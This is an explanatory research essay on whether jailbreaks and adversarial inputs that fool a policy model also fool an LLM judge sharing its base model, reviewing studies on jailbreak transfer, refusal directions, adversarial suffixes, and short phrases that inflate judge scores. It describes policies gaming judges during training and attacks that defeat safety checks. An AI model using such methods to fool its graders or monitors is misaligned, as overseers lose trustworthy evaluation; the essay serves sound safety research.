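# Do inputs that fool a language model also fool a judge built from the same base?

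## Judges built from the same base as the model they judge

Developers now use language models to grade text when they compare models, filter training data or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A language model in this role is a judge, and the model whose output it grades is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the system that acts and learns. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, in which a model with weights $\theta$ takes $n$ samples and a context $C$ and returns a result $R$. The context holds the instructions, the criteria and sometimes worked examples. The result is an absolute score or verdict for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more. The judge may be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or one fine-tuned for judging.

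Developers make both policies and judges by further training a base model, which is a checkpoint, or saved set of trained weights. A judge can have the same base as the policy it judges, and often does. People who rely on such a judge have reason to ask whether an input or answer that defeats the policy will also fool the judge and, if so, whether the shared base is the cause.

### From verdict to reward

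In a common set-up for reasoning tasks, the judge receives a question, a reference solution and the policy's answer, and replies YES or NO. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), YES gives the policy a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. Some judges work without a reference. One baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge one response at a time; a "Yes" earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. A reward model gives a numerical score instead of a verdict. In each case, the training algorithm receives only the number, so it treats a wrong answer that the judge accepted the same way as a right one.

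A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek still used for its V4 models in 2026. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the original work), the judge or reward model scores each of them, and the algorithm turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

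Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two other terms keep each update small and the policy close to a reference model. The older method, PPO, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's mean score instead. Later variants change the details; Dr. GRPO, for example, corrects a bias that can favour longer answers (*OR Else*, 2026).

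Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question and the judge correctly accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.73. Now suppose that on a harder question all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.65. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the single false acceptance pushes the policy harder than either correct answer to the easier question.

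### Why developers reuse the base

The most obvious reason for a judge to share a base with the model it judges is cost. Training a large model from scratch is prohibitively expensive, so most developers fine-tune a checkpoint that someone else has released (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *One Leak Away*). Fine-tuning saves money on the judge too. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B and the policy from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which is a fine-tune of that base.

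Convenience is another reason to use a judge built from the same base. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward for answer quality in which the base model writes a reference response and then compares the policy's response with it. Using one model for both jobs meant the team didn't need a separate server for the reference responses. It also meant the judge had to be the base model, and because this worked reasonably well, the team did not try stronger judges.

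Other developers want the judge to share the policy's abilities. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy's weights as the critic. The critic compares candidate lines of reasoning in pairs, and each candidate's reward is its average result against the rest of its group. The stated advantages are that the method needs no outside judge and that the critic's standard stays close to what the policy can do. The method also keeps a separate reward for the final outcome, so the critic mainly separates candidates that the outcome reward scores equally.

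The largest developers use judges built from the same base for tasks that have no automatic check. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K2 describes a model that acts as its own critic, using written criteria to give feedback on tasks such as research reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing separate scalar reward models with the policy network itself for tasks that are hard to verify, and using reinforcement learning to train the network's judging as well as its answers. The report justifies this on the grounds that the judge can draw on the policy's full reasoning ability and needs only a small set of human annotations, and it calls the resulting scoring "highly robust". The argument is reasonable for accuracy, because the judge can use every gain in the policy's reasoning. But the judge can also make any mistake that remains in the policy, and average accuracy gives little information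 about inputs that were selected because they defeat the policy.

### Degrees of common lineage

"Same base" covers several relations, and the evidence in later sections comes from different ones. From closest to loosest:

1. **The same weights with another prompt.** One network answers, and under a different prompt it grades. In DeepSeek-V4 training changes policy and judge together. A frozen judge, like the copy of Qwen3.5-9B above, starts out identical to the policy and stays where it is while training moves the policy away.
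2. **Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint.** The policy and reward model of DeepSeekMath are an example. Two judges can also be related in this way: Zhao and colleagues made their judge Master-RM-7B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the checkpoint behind an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM.
3. **Two sizes of one family.** A family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. Its members tend to share an architecture and much of their training data, but different sizes usually share no weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.6 trillion, and each has a base model of its own.
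4. **A model distilled from the other.** Distillation trains a student model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher. The two may come from different developers and have no weights in common.
5. **Unrelated models.** These come from different developers, with no known distillation between them. The word "known" is necessary because developers seldom disclose their training data.

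A judge can also be related to another model in more than one way. Multi-sub RM is a smaller relative of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and was also distilled from its verdicts.

This ranking follows how much the two models have in common. Experiments would have to show whether their errors overlap in the same order, and the closest thing to a direct comparison measures favouritism. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two "student" copies of Mistral-7B, one on answers written by GPT-4o and the other on answers written by Gemini-1.5-flash. Both large models then judged the students against each other. The score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average.

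With the teachers as judges, the score averaged 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers (GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro), and to 2.8% when they were older members of the two families. A second round of distillation hardly weakened the effect. For students trained on an earlier student's answers, and so only indirectly on the judge's, the score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the training instructions. None of these students shared weights with its judge. Distillation by itself can therefore transfer a judge's preferences to a policy, and it may matter more for favouritism than its fourth place in the list suggests.

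The effect is not universal. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with LLaMA-3.3, the score for the Mistral students was about zero. Favouritism also differs from being fooled, because a judge that prefers a familiar style between two acceptable answers may still reject a wrong one. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

Judges from different providers can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The mean error correlation was 0.42 between leading commercial judges from different providers, 0.40 among Gemini judges, and 0.07 between a leading commercial judge and an open-weight one. The experiment does not identify the cause, but the pattern suggests that models of similar ability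 share errors regardless of who built them.

### Three ways for a failure to spread

The question of whether "the same thing" fools both models runs together three situations.

In one case, the same input fools both the policy (the model being judged) and the judge. A user sends a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse. The policy complies, and the judge, which reads both the prompt and the answer, rates the exchange harmless. The jailbreak can fool the judge only if the judge sees the prompt or the answer repeats the jailbreak text.

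The policy's output can also fool the judge even if nothing fooled the policy. The output may be a near-empty phrase that training happened to reward, or it may be an ordinary mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. A shared base could plausibly matter here, since two models with the same training may have learnt the same falsehood.

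In the remaining case, an answer that fools one judge, found by deliberate search or by training a policy against that judge, also fools a second judge. The relevant lineage here is between the two judges, and the policy may be unrelated to both. Developers who use a second judge to check the first rely on the second not being fooled by the same answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which policies trained on one judge's verdicts made errors that also fooled judges from other families.

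A policy is fooled when it gives a forbidden answer, whereas a judge is fooled when it gives a wrong verdict. Even a single set of weights can fail at one task and succeed at the other. For example, a model may comply with a harmful request when asked to answer it, but still label the result harmful when asked to grade it. So a jailbreak that works on models fine-tuned from a policy gives some reason to worry about a judge fine-tuned from the same model, but it doesn't show how often that judge is wrong.

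### Measuring transfer

An input or answer transfers when it was found against one model and also succeeds against another. For jailbreaks, Tan and colleagues use the *transfer success rate*, which is the number of prompts that succeed on both the source model and the target model, divided by all the prompts in the set, including those that failed on the source. If 400 of 1,000 hypothetical prompts succeed on the source and 100 of those also succeed on the target, the transfer success rate is 10%, even though 25% of the prompts that succeeded on the source also succeeded on the target. A low rate can therefore mean weak transfer or a weak attack on the source. Tan and colleagues also use a language model to classify which prompts succeeded, so this judge's errors can affect the measurement of the policy's failures.

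The basic measure for a judge is its *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct. The FPR doesn't measure how often the policy produces those answers, which also affects how much harm a high rate does in training.

Neither rate says whether policy and judge fail together. For that one needs the *lift*, which divides the judge's miss rate on inputs that fooled the policy by its miss rate overall:

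$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{policy fooled})}{P(\text{judge misses})}$$

A miss is a bad answer that the judge passes. A lift of 1 means the policy's failures are no harder for the judge to catch than other bad answers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts to a policy, and 200 of them produce a forbidden answer. On a separate, larger set of forbidden answers, the judge missed 10%. If its misses are independent of the policy's failures, it will let through about 20 of the 200. If it misses 60% of the 200 instead, it will let through 120, and the lift is 6. A developer who assumed independence would expect 2% of the prompts to defeat both safeguards, but in this second case 12% would.

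The judge's overall miss rate has to come from a separate set, because the judge had nothing to miss on the 800 prompts that the policy refused. A 10% miss rate over the same 1,000 prompts would also mean only 100 misses in total, so 120 would be impossible and the lift could not exceed 5.

### Weak judges and related judges

A high lift alone doesn't show that the shared base causes the judge's misses. The prompts that fool a policy may produce answers that are hard for any judge, perhaps because they present the harmful content as a story or a technical exercise. Suppose an unrelated judge, also with an overall miss rate of 10%, misses 40% of the 200 answers in the example, giving it a lift of 4. Then most of the same-base judge's lift of 6 comes from the difficulty of the answers, and the shared base can explain only the difference.

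The comparison is fair because the two judges are equally accurate overall. Many comparisons don't match the judges' accuracy, which is the main confound in this subject because a same-base judge may be fooled just because it is weak. The policy models used in research are often small, so a judge built from the same base is small too, while the outside judge may be a much larger commercial model. If the small judge does worse, its size explains the result as well as its shared base does.

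There is good evidence that a judge's ability matters in its own right. Krumdick and colleagues, cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), found that without a reference answer, judges struggle to assess correctness on questions they cannot answer themselves. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports on policies trained under judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy kept benefiting from larger judges even when they were larger than the policy itself, at least when the judges gave verdicts without written reasoning.

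Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and applies it to nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The judges worked without reference answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

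Goel and colleagues found that all the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They were 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges below 10 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three with 70 billion or more, so the effect tends to be larger in smaller judges, which are the most likely to share a base with the model they judge. But the measure compares answers, and two models can answer alike without sharing a base, so the result is more direct evidence of shared errors than of shared descent.

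A fair test of whether sharing a base matters would vary the judge's base model while holding its accuracy fixed. This is hard because size, ability and family tend to change together. In one condition of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge is smaller than the policy, but it comes from another family and solves the problems about as well as the policy does, so the condition does not isolate the effect of a weaker judge.

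A crossed design can largely separate the effect of a shared base from a judge's general weakness. Two judges built from different bases each grade two policies, one from each base. A judge that is merely weak should miss more errors than the other judge on both policies. If each judge misses more errors than the other on the policy from its own base, general weakness cannot explain the result.

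## Similar internal representations and the transfer of jailbreaks

A fine-tuned model shares almost everything with the model it comes from, so when the same jailbreak works on both, it is hard to tell why. One possible cause is a similar representation, the vector of internal activations that encodes an input and from which the later layers compute the reply. If two models encode prompts similarly, a disguise that leads one to encode a harmful request as harmless may well have the same effect on the other.

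If jailbreaks transfer because models represent text similarly, sharing a base matters only indirectly. Two models with no weights in common can also develop similar representations, so a judge from another developer could be as vulnerable to jailbreaks that work on the policy as a judge built from the policy's own base. Sharing a base would still be a quick way to get similar representations, since a fine-tuned model starts with those of its base.

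*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) tests this account on 20 safety-trained, open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models range from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring strength and similarity

The team applied 33 ready-made jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gives 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, about two million answers in all. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a reply that was fully harmful and helpful. Two numbers summarise the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ of an input $p$ on a model $M$:

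$$\mu(p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \delta(p, M) = \max_j s_j$$

The mean score, $\mu$, is the jailbreak's *strength*, and the maximum, $\delta$, is its *success*. An input that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used no jailbreaks at all. They fed each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt they then found the 100 other prompts whose vectors lay closest and drew an arrow to each. The arrows form a graph $G_M$ of which prompts the model treats as alike. The similarity of two models is the number of arrows that appear in both graphs, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

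$$\text{sim}(M, M') = \frac{|G_M \cap G_{M'}|}{|G_M \cup G_{M'}|}$$

For example, a graph could have four prompts (a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a tax question and a question about a rental contract), with one arrow from each. In the first model's graph, the two recipes point to each other, and so do the tax and contract questions. The second model's graph differs only in that the tax question points to the cake recipe, perhaps because both involve arithmetic. The graphs share three of five distinct arrows, so their similarity is 0.6.

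Because the method compares neighbourhoods rather than the vectors themselves, it works for models with different tokenisers and vector lengths. It comes from research on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the conjecture that models converge on similar representations even when their architecture and training differ. If two models arranged the prompts at random, about one neighbour in 100 would match, giving a similarity of roughly 0.005. The team rarely saw values above 0.5.

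The team also measured transfer, by testing how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target model. Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. Each pair's score is the probability that an input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than an input that fails on the target. Guessing would give 0.5. Because similarity between two models is the same in both directions, the team averaged the scores for the two directions, leaving one score for each of the 190 unordered pairs.

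This score compares rankings, so it can be high even when few jailbreaks work. If only five of the 10,329 inputs jailbreak a target, and those five are the strongest on the source, the score is a perfect 1, but the transfer success rate that Tan and colleagues use would be tiny.

### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

No highly similar pair of models in this sample showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the relationship between similarity and transfer "a loose correlation". It was tighter among the models with at least 14 billion parameters.

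Some of those dissimilar pairs may show strong transfer because of the type of jailbreak used. Several strategies ask the model to play a character or appeal to its helpfulness, which may work on almost any model that has learnt to be helpful. These persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which scramble or encode the request. A cipher works only if the target can decode it, and models differ in that ability for reasons that have little to do with safety.

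Pairs of models from the same family had more similar representations than pairs from different families. Angell attributed this to shared training data and to distillation of one family member from another. But developers also tend to give models in a family the same kind of safety training, which could make them fail on the same jailbreaks even if their similar representations played no part. A correlation across existing models can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to change how similar two models' representations are and test whether jailbreak transfer changes too.

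### Making one model more like another

Angell and colleagues made this change by distillation across families. They trained a student on the answers a teacher from another family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions, in one pass through the data. They also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training, because further training on harmless answers alone breaks a model's refusals. The teacher never received a harmful request, so the student never saw how the teacher responds to one.

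Similarity rose in all three pairs. Distilling Gemma-2 27B into Qwen-2.5 14B raised it from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before distillation and about 59 after. Similarity rose by between 0.10 and 0.12 when the team distilled Llama-3.1 8B into Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 7B into Llama-3.2 3B. It hardly changed when they distilled within a family, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into one with 3 billion. They take this as a sign that there is a limit to how closely distillation can align two models.

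Transfer from student to teacher also rose. The team measured this more directly, as the average success on the teacher of jailbreaks whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold. It rose at every threshold they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell described the gains as a little marginal for the two smaller pairs and larger for the pair with 14 and 27 billion parameters. The team also optimised new attacks on each student before and after distillation, and those made after distillation transferred better. The improvement was again small for the smallest models, but Angell put it at almost 50% for a larger pair and at more than that for the largest. There were only three pairs, and they differ in family as well as size, so attributing the larger gains to size is a guess.

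This is the causal part of the study, because the team deliberately changed one model and transfer increased. The result for the ready-made jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Distillation doesn't change the teacher, which is the target, so each of these jailbreaks works as well on the teacher as before. Average transfer can rise only because a different set of jailbreaks is now strong on the student. The student may have become vulnerable to jailbreaks that already worked on the teacher, or resistant to jailbreaks that the teacher also resists.

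Suppose ten jailbreaks are strong on the student and three of them also work on the teacher, so the transfer rate is 30%. If distillation teaches the student to resist four of the seven that the teacher resists, six remain strong on the student. Three of those six work on the teacher, so the transfer rate rises to 50%, although no jailbreak has become more effective against either model.

One role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but little effect on Llama-3.1 8B. After distillation from the Llama model, the Qwen model began to refuse it. Angell presented this as a single striking example, chosen because this jailbreak had the largest gap between models. It suggests that training a student on a teacher's harmless answers can pass on the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks as well as its weaknesses. When an audience member asked whether the resistance came from this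 particular teacher or from fine-tuning in general, Angell said the evidence did not distinguish between the two.

This caveat matters less for shared failures than for the claim that students inherit vulnerabilities. A developer who wants a judge to catch what the policy misses cares about overlap, and the overlap between the student's failures and the teacher's grew whatever the cause. The caveat also doesn't apply to the optimised attacks, since the teacher received new inputs each time. A control in which the same student learns from a third model's harmless answers would strengthen the case most. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to that teacher could not be the reason.

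Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer curves followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole network. That's plausible, but it also means that the similarity score is a rough proxy for whatever makes jailbreaks transfer.

The finding is related to work on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) study this in a safety setting in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They push two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, towards undesirable behaviour to varying degrees, then distil students from them on benign data only. A judge distilled from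 a policy's harmless outputs, or from the same teacher as the policy, could pick up traits this way even if a developer has screened every training example.

### Suffixes that failed within a family

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) reports very different results. The paper studies adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often meaningless, that a search program optimises against one model and an attacker then adds to a harmful request. In tests on 13 open models, the suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently, although earlier work had given them a reputation for working on many models at once.

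Meade and colleagues measured how much the share of harmful answers rose when the suffix was added, which corrects for models that answer some harmful requests anyway. They optimised three suffixes for each source model on 25 harmful instructions and tested them on the same 25. When the sources were Vicuna and Guanaco models, the average rise was close to zero on all six models that had received preference training for safety. Preference training, by reinforcement learning or a related method, teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. Suffixes optimised on the preference-trained models didn't transfer reliably either. Those from Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

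These two models have the same developer, the same generation of pretraining and the same kind of safety training. If being in the same family were enough for a jailbreak to transfer, we would expect it to transfer between them. The representation study's 20 models include no Llama 2 model, so nobody has shown that this pair is highly similar by that measure, and the two studies do not contradict each other outright. But models in the same family tended to be more similar in that study, so the difference still needs explaining.

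### Accounting for the difference

Separate weights may contribute to the limited transfer between the two Llama 2 models, which differ in size, but they can't fully explain it. The students and teachers in the distillation experiment also had separate weights, and transfer between them increased.

Separate weights may matter a great deal for optimised suffixes, though, because a search program tunes each suffix to the exact parameters of its source model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) attributes the limited transfer of optimised sequences to this kind of overfitting. A role-play prompt in ordinary language depends instead on what its words mean, which any competent model has to represent somehow. The large set of ready-made jailbreaks contained many prompts like this.

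*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an extreme version of the same contrast. Its experiments include attacks that change a language model's internal representations directly and leave the text alone. These attacks jailbroke the models they targeted but failed to transfer to others. The paper also includes a proof for a simple setting in which two networks compute the same function using different representations. Any input that fools one network must also fool the other, but the same change to their internal activations can affect them differently.

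The type of attack doesn't fully explain transfer, however. Meade and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, a method that produces fluent text, and again found poor transfer to the preference-trained models. Those models resisted most attacks, including attacks made specifically for them. Suffixes optimised against Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, which is one more harmful answer across the 25 instructions. Because these suffixes hardly worked on the model they were optimised against, their failure on Llama2-7B-Chat is weak evidence about transfer. The failure of the 7B model's suffixes on the 13B model is stronger evidence only to the extent that those suffixes worked on the 7B model. The representation study, by contrast, included an attack's strength on the source model in its analysis and found it to be one of the two factors that shape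 transfer.

It is harder to tell which study scored jailbreaks more strictly, because the differences between their methods have opposite effects. Meade, Patel and Reddy generated one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token and stopping at 64 tokens. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the best one to measure success. If a jailbreak draws a harmful answer one time in ten, ten samples will include at least one about 65% of the time, while the single most likely answer will usually be a refusal. The ten-sample method therefore finds more successes. But their scoring is also stricter, since an answer must be both harmful and useful to score highly. They found that weaker judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak just because it isn't a refusal, which inflates measured transfer.

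Some direct evidence suggests that scoring was not the main reason for the disagreement. In one experiment, Meade, Patel and Reddy reused the set-up of the earlier work that had reported strong transfer, including its lenient scoring rule, which matches strings instead of judging content. Their results were similar to the original ones for Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the two Vicuna models. They saw no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat, which the earlier work had not reported on, even under the lenient rule. They concluded that the choice of target models explains the disagreement.

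I find that the more persuasive reading would give safety training a larger role than the representation study does.

Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala are all fine-tunes of Meta's Llama models, and suffixes from the Vicuna models worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. Suffixes from two of the three sets of source models also had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, which comes from a different developer. None of these three targets had preference training, whereas the Llama 2 models, which did, resisted the suffixes. In these tests, how a model learned to refuse seems to have mattered more than which base model it came from.

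### The refusal direction

A closer look at what suffixes do inside a model helps to connect the two studies. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, build on the discovery by Arditi and colleagues of a *refusal direction*. To find it, one records a model's activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one:

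$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. The vector therefore affects refusal rather than only correlating with it.

Ball and colleagues use the refusal direction $\mathbf{v}$ to define three properties. *Refusal connectivity* is how far a harmful prompt's activations $\mathbf{a}$ point along the refusal direction without a suffix, $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle$. *Suffix push* is how much the suffix reduces refusal connectivity, $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v} \rangle$, where $\mathbf{a}'$ are the activations with the suffix. *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles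 to the refusal direction. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activations from (5, 2) to (2, 3), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

The team tested how well these properties predict success on four models, using 100 harmful requests. They optimised 100 suffixes per request for each of the two smallest models, or 10,000 per model, and used one existing suffix per request for the two larger ones. Most of the tests concern transfer between requests on a single model. The table gives coefficients from logistic regressions that each use one property. A coefficient of 1 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the property multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

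| Property | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| Suffix push | 1.21 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 1.53 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.00 |

Orthogonal shift helped on all four models, and push helped on all but Vicuna. When the team put the properties into one regression, push had a positive effect on Vicuna too, and it had the largest coefficient on the other three models. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

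Ball and colleagues also examined transfer between one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the pattern of effects largely matched the pattern within Qwen. In the other direction, there were so few successes that no property had a statistically significant effect. Similarity alone does not easily explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. They describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned model, and a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may be stronger than Qwen requires.

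Two interventions test whether the properties affect how often jailbreaks succeed. In one, the team had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, though the correlations were small (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). In the other, the team changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a greater push or a greater orthogonal shift. At the best setting, favouring push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. Too much weight on either lowered the rate below its starting point.

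These results support a modest causal role. The first comparison uses the best of six settings, and the second rests on 53 successes against 29, from suffixes that the team reused across the same 20 requests. Both changes to the search were tested on transfer between requests within Llama 3.2, so neither shows that greater push helps a suffix transfer to another model.

Other evidence suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to suffixes. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a vector from the activations of one class of jailbreaks and used it to make jailbreaks of quite different classes less effective. If many jailbreaks act on the same internal mechanisms, models that share those mechanisms could share the weakness, and a judge's vulnerability would depend on how much it uses them.

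### Why shared representations are not enough

All 20 models in the representation study answered requests, so the study did not test judges. Angell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should put more effort into external classifiers, which are separate from the model whose text they check. Their experiments did not test how much this would help if the classifier and the model it checks came from the same base.

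At Angell's talk, an audience member asked him to imagine a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts but completely different refusal behaviour. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for measuring similarity, so finding a correlation with them is all the more impressive. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the counterexample. A policy and a judge built from the same base are much like the two Llamas, because further training has prepared them for different tasks.

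The following example is invented for illustration. A policy and two judges encode inputs in the same two-dimensional space. The jailbreak suffix from the earlier example shifts the activations by (3, 1), which is three units away from refusal and one unit sideways. Each model has a *readout*, a vector $\mathbf{w}$ that determines which part of the shift affects its decision. The decision flips when $\mathbf{w} \cdot (3, 1)$ exceeds 2.

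| Model | Readout $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{w} \cdot (3, 1)$ | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | (1, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| Judge A | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| Judge B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 | Yes |

All three models have identical activations, so the nearest-neighbour measure gives every pair a similarity of 1. Yet the jailbreak fools the policy and Judge B but not Judge A. A failure can spread even when the readouts don't match closely. Any readout of length 1 within about 69 degrees of the policy's on one side, or 32 degrees on the other, would also flip. The limits differ because the sideways part of the shift helps the attack on one side and hinders it on the other.

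A different input could reverse the pattern. A shift of (1, 3) does not change the policy's decision, because its readout gives 1, but it flips the decisions of Judge A, whose readout gives 3, and Judge B, whose readout gives 2.6. Judge B is the only one of the three that both inputs fool, because it reads a mixture of both components. If Judge B had the same readout but needed a value above 3.5 to change its decision, neither input would fool it.

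The example assumes that the policy and judge have the same activations, which makes shared failure more likely. Even a judge with exactly the policy's weights receives the jailbreak inside a grading prompt, along with the policy's answer and an instruction to assess that answer. Its activations will differ from those of the policy, which received the jailbreak as a request to carry out. A suffix optimized against the policy may therefore be much less effective against the judge.

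Researchers could measure much of this in real models by finding the refusal direction in the policy and the direction that separates "harmful" from "harmless" verdicts in a judge from the same base, then recording how far each jailbreak moves each model along its own direction. They could compare the results with those for a judge that has the same overall accuracy but a different base. The two directions seem most likely to overlap when the judge's task is to recognise harm, because the refusal direction is defined as the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A judge that checks a mathematical answer against a reference solution probably doesn't rely on that direction, so the inputs that fool it probably work in some other way.

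## Near-empty answers that judges accept as correct

The strings that fool a grading judge can be much simpler than a jailbreak, and an attacker can find them without access to that judge. In an early demonstration, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used a search program to find phrases of up to four words that raise the score of whatever text they follow. The program queried only FlanT5-xl, a judge with 3 billion parameters. The team then tried the same phrases on Llama2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-chat and GPT-3.5, which come from other developers and share no base with FlanT5-xl.

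The judges rated machine-written news summaries and dialogue replies from 1 to 5, without reference answers. The table gives the mean score for overall quality before and after the team added a four-word phrase specific to each task.

| Judge | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (source) | 3.73 → 4.74 | 2.93 → 4.63 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B-chat | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
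| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

Each news article came with 16 summaries. On Llama2, adding the phrase to one summary moved it from the middle of the ranking to a mean rank of 2.3. The same phrases did not work on Mistral and GPT-3.5, where three of the four scores fell slightly. But the first three words of the dialogue phrase raised GPT-3.5's score from 2.57 to 3.61, and a phrase made to inflate ratings of a dialogue's continuity raised Mistral's score for that quality from 2.01 to 3.27. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases may overfit the source model. Phrases can transfer between judges that don't share a base, but in these tests transfer depended on the target judge, the quality it was rating and the number of words in the phrase.

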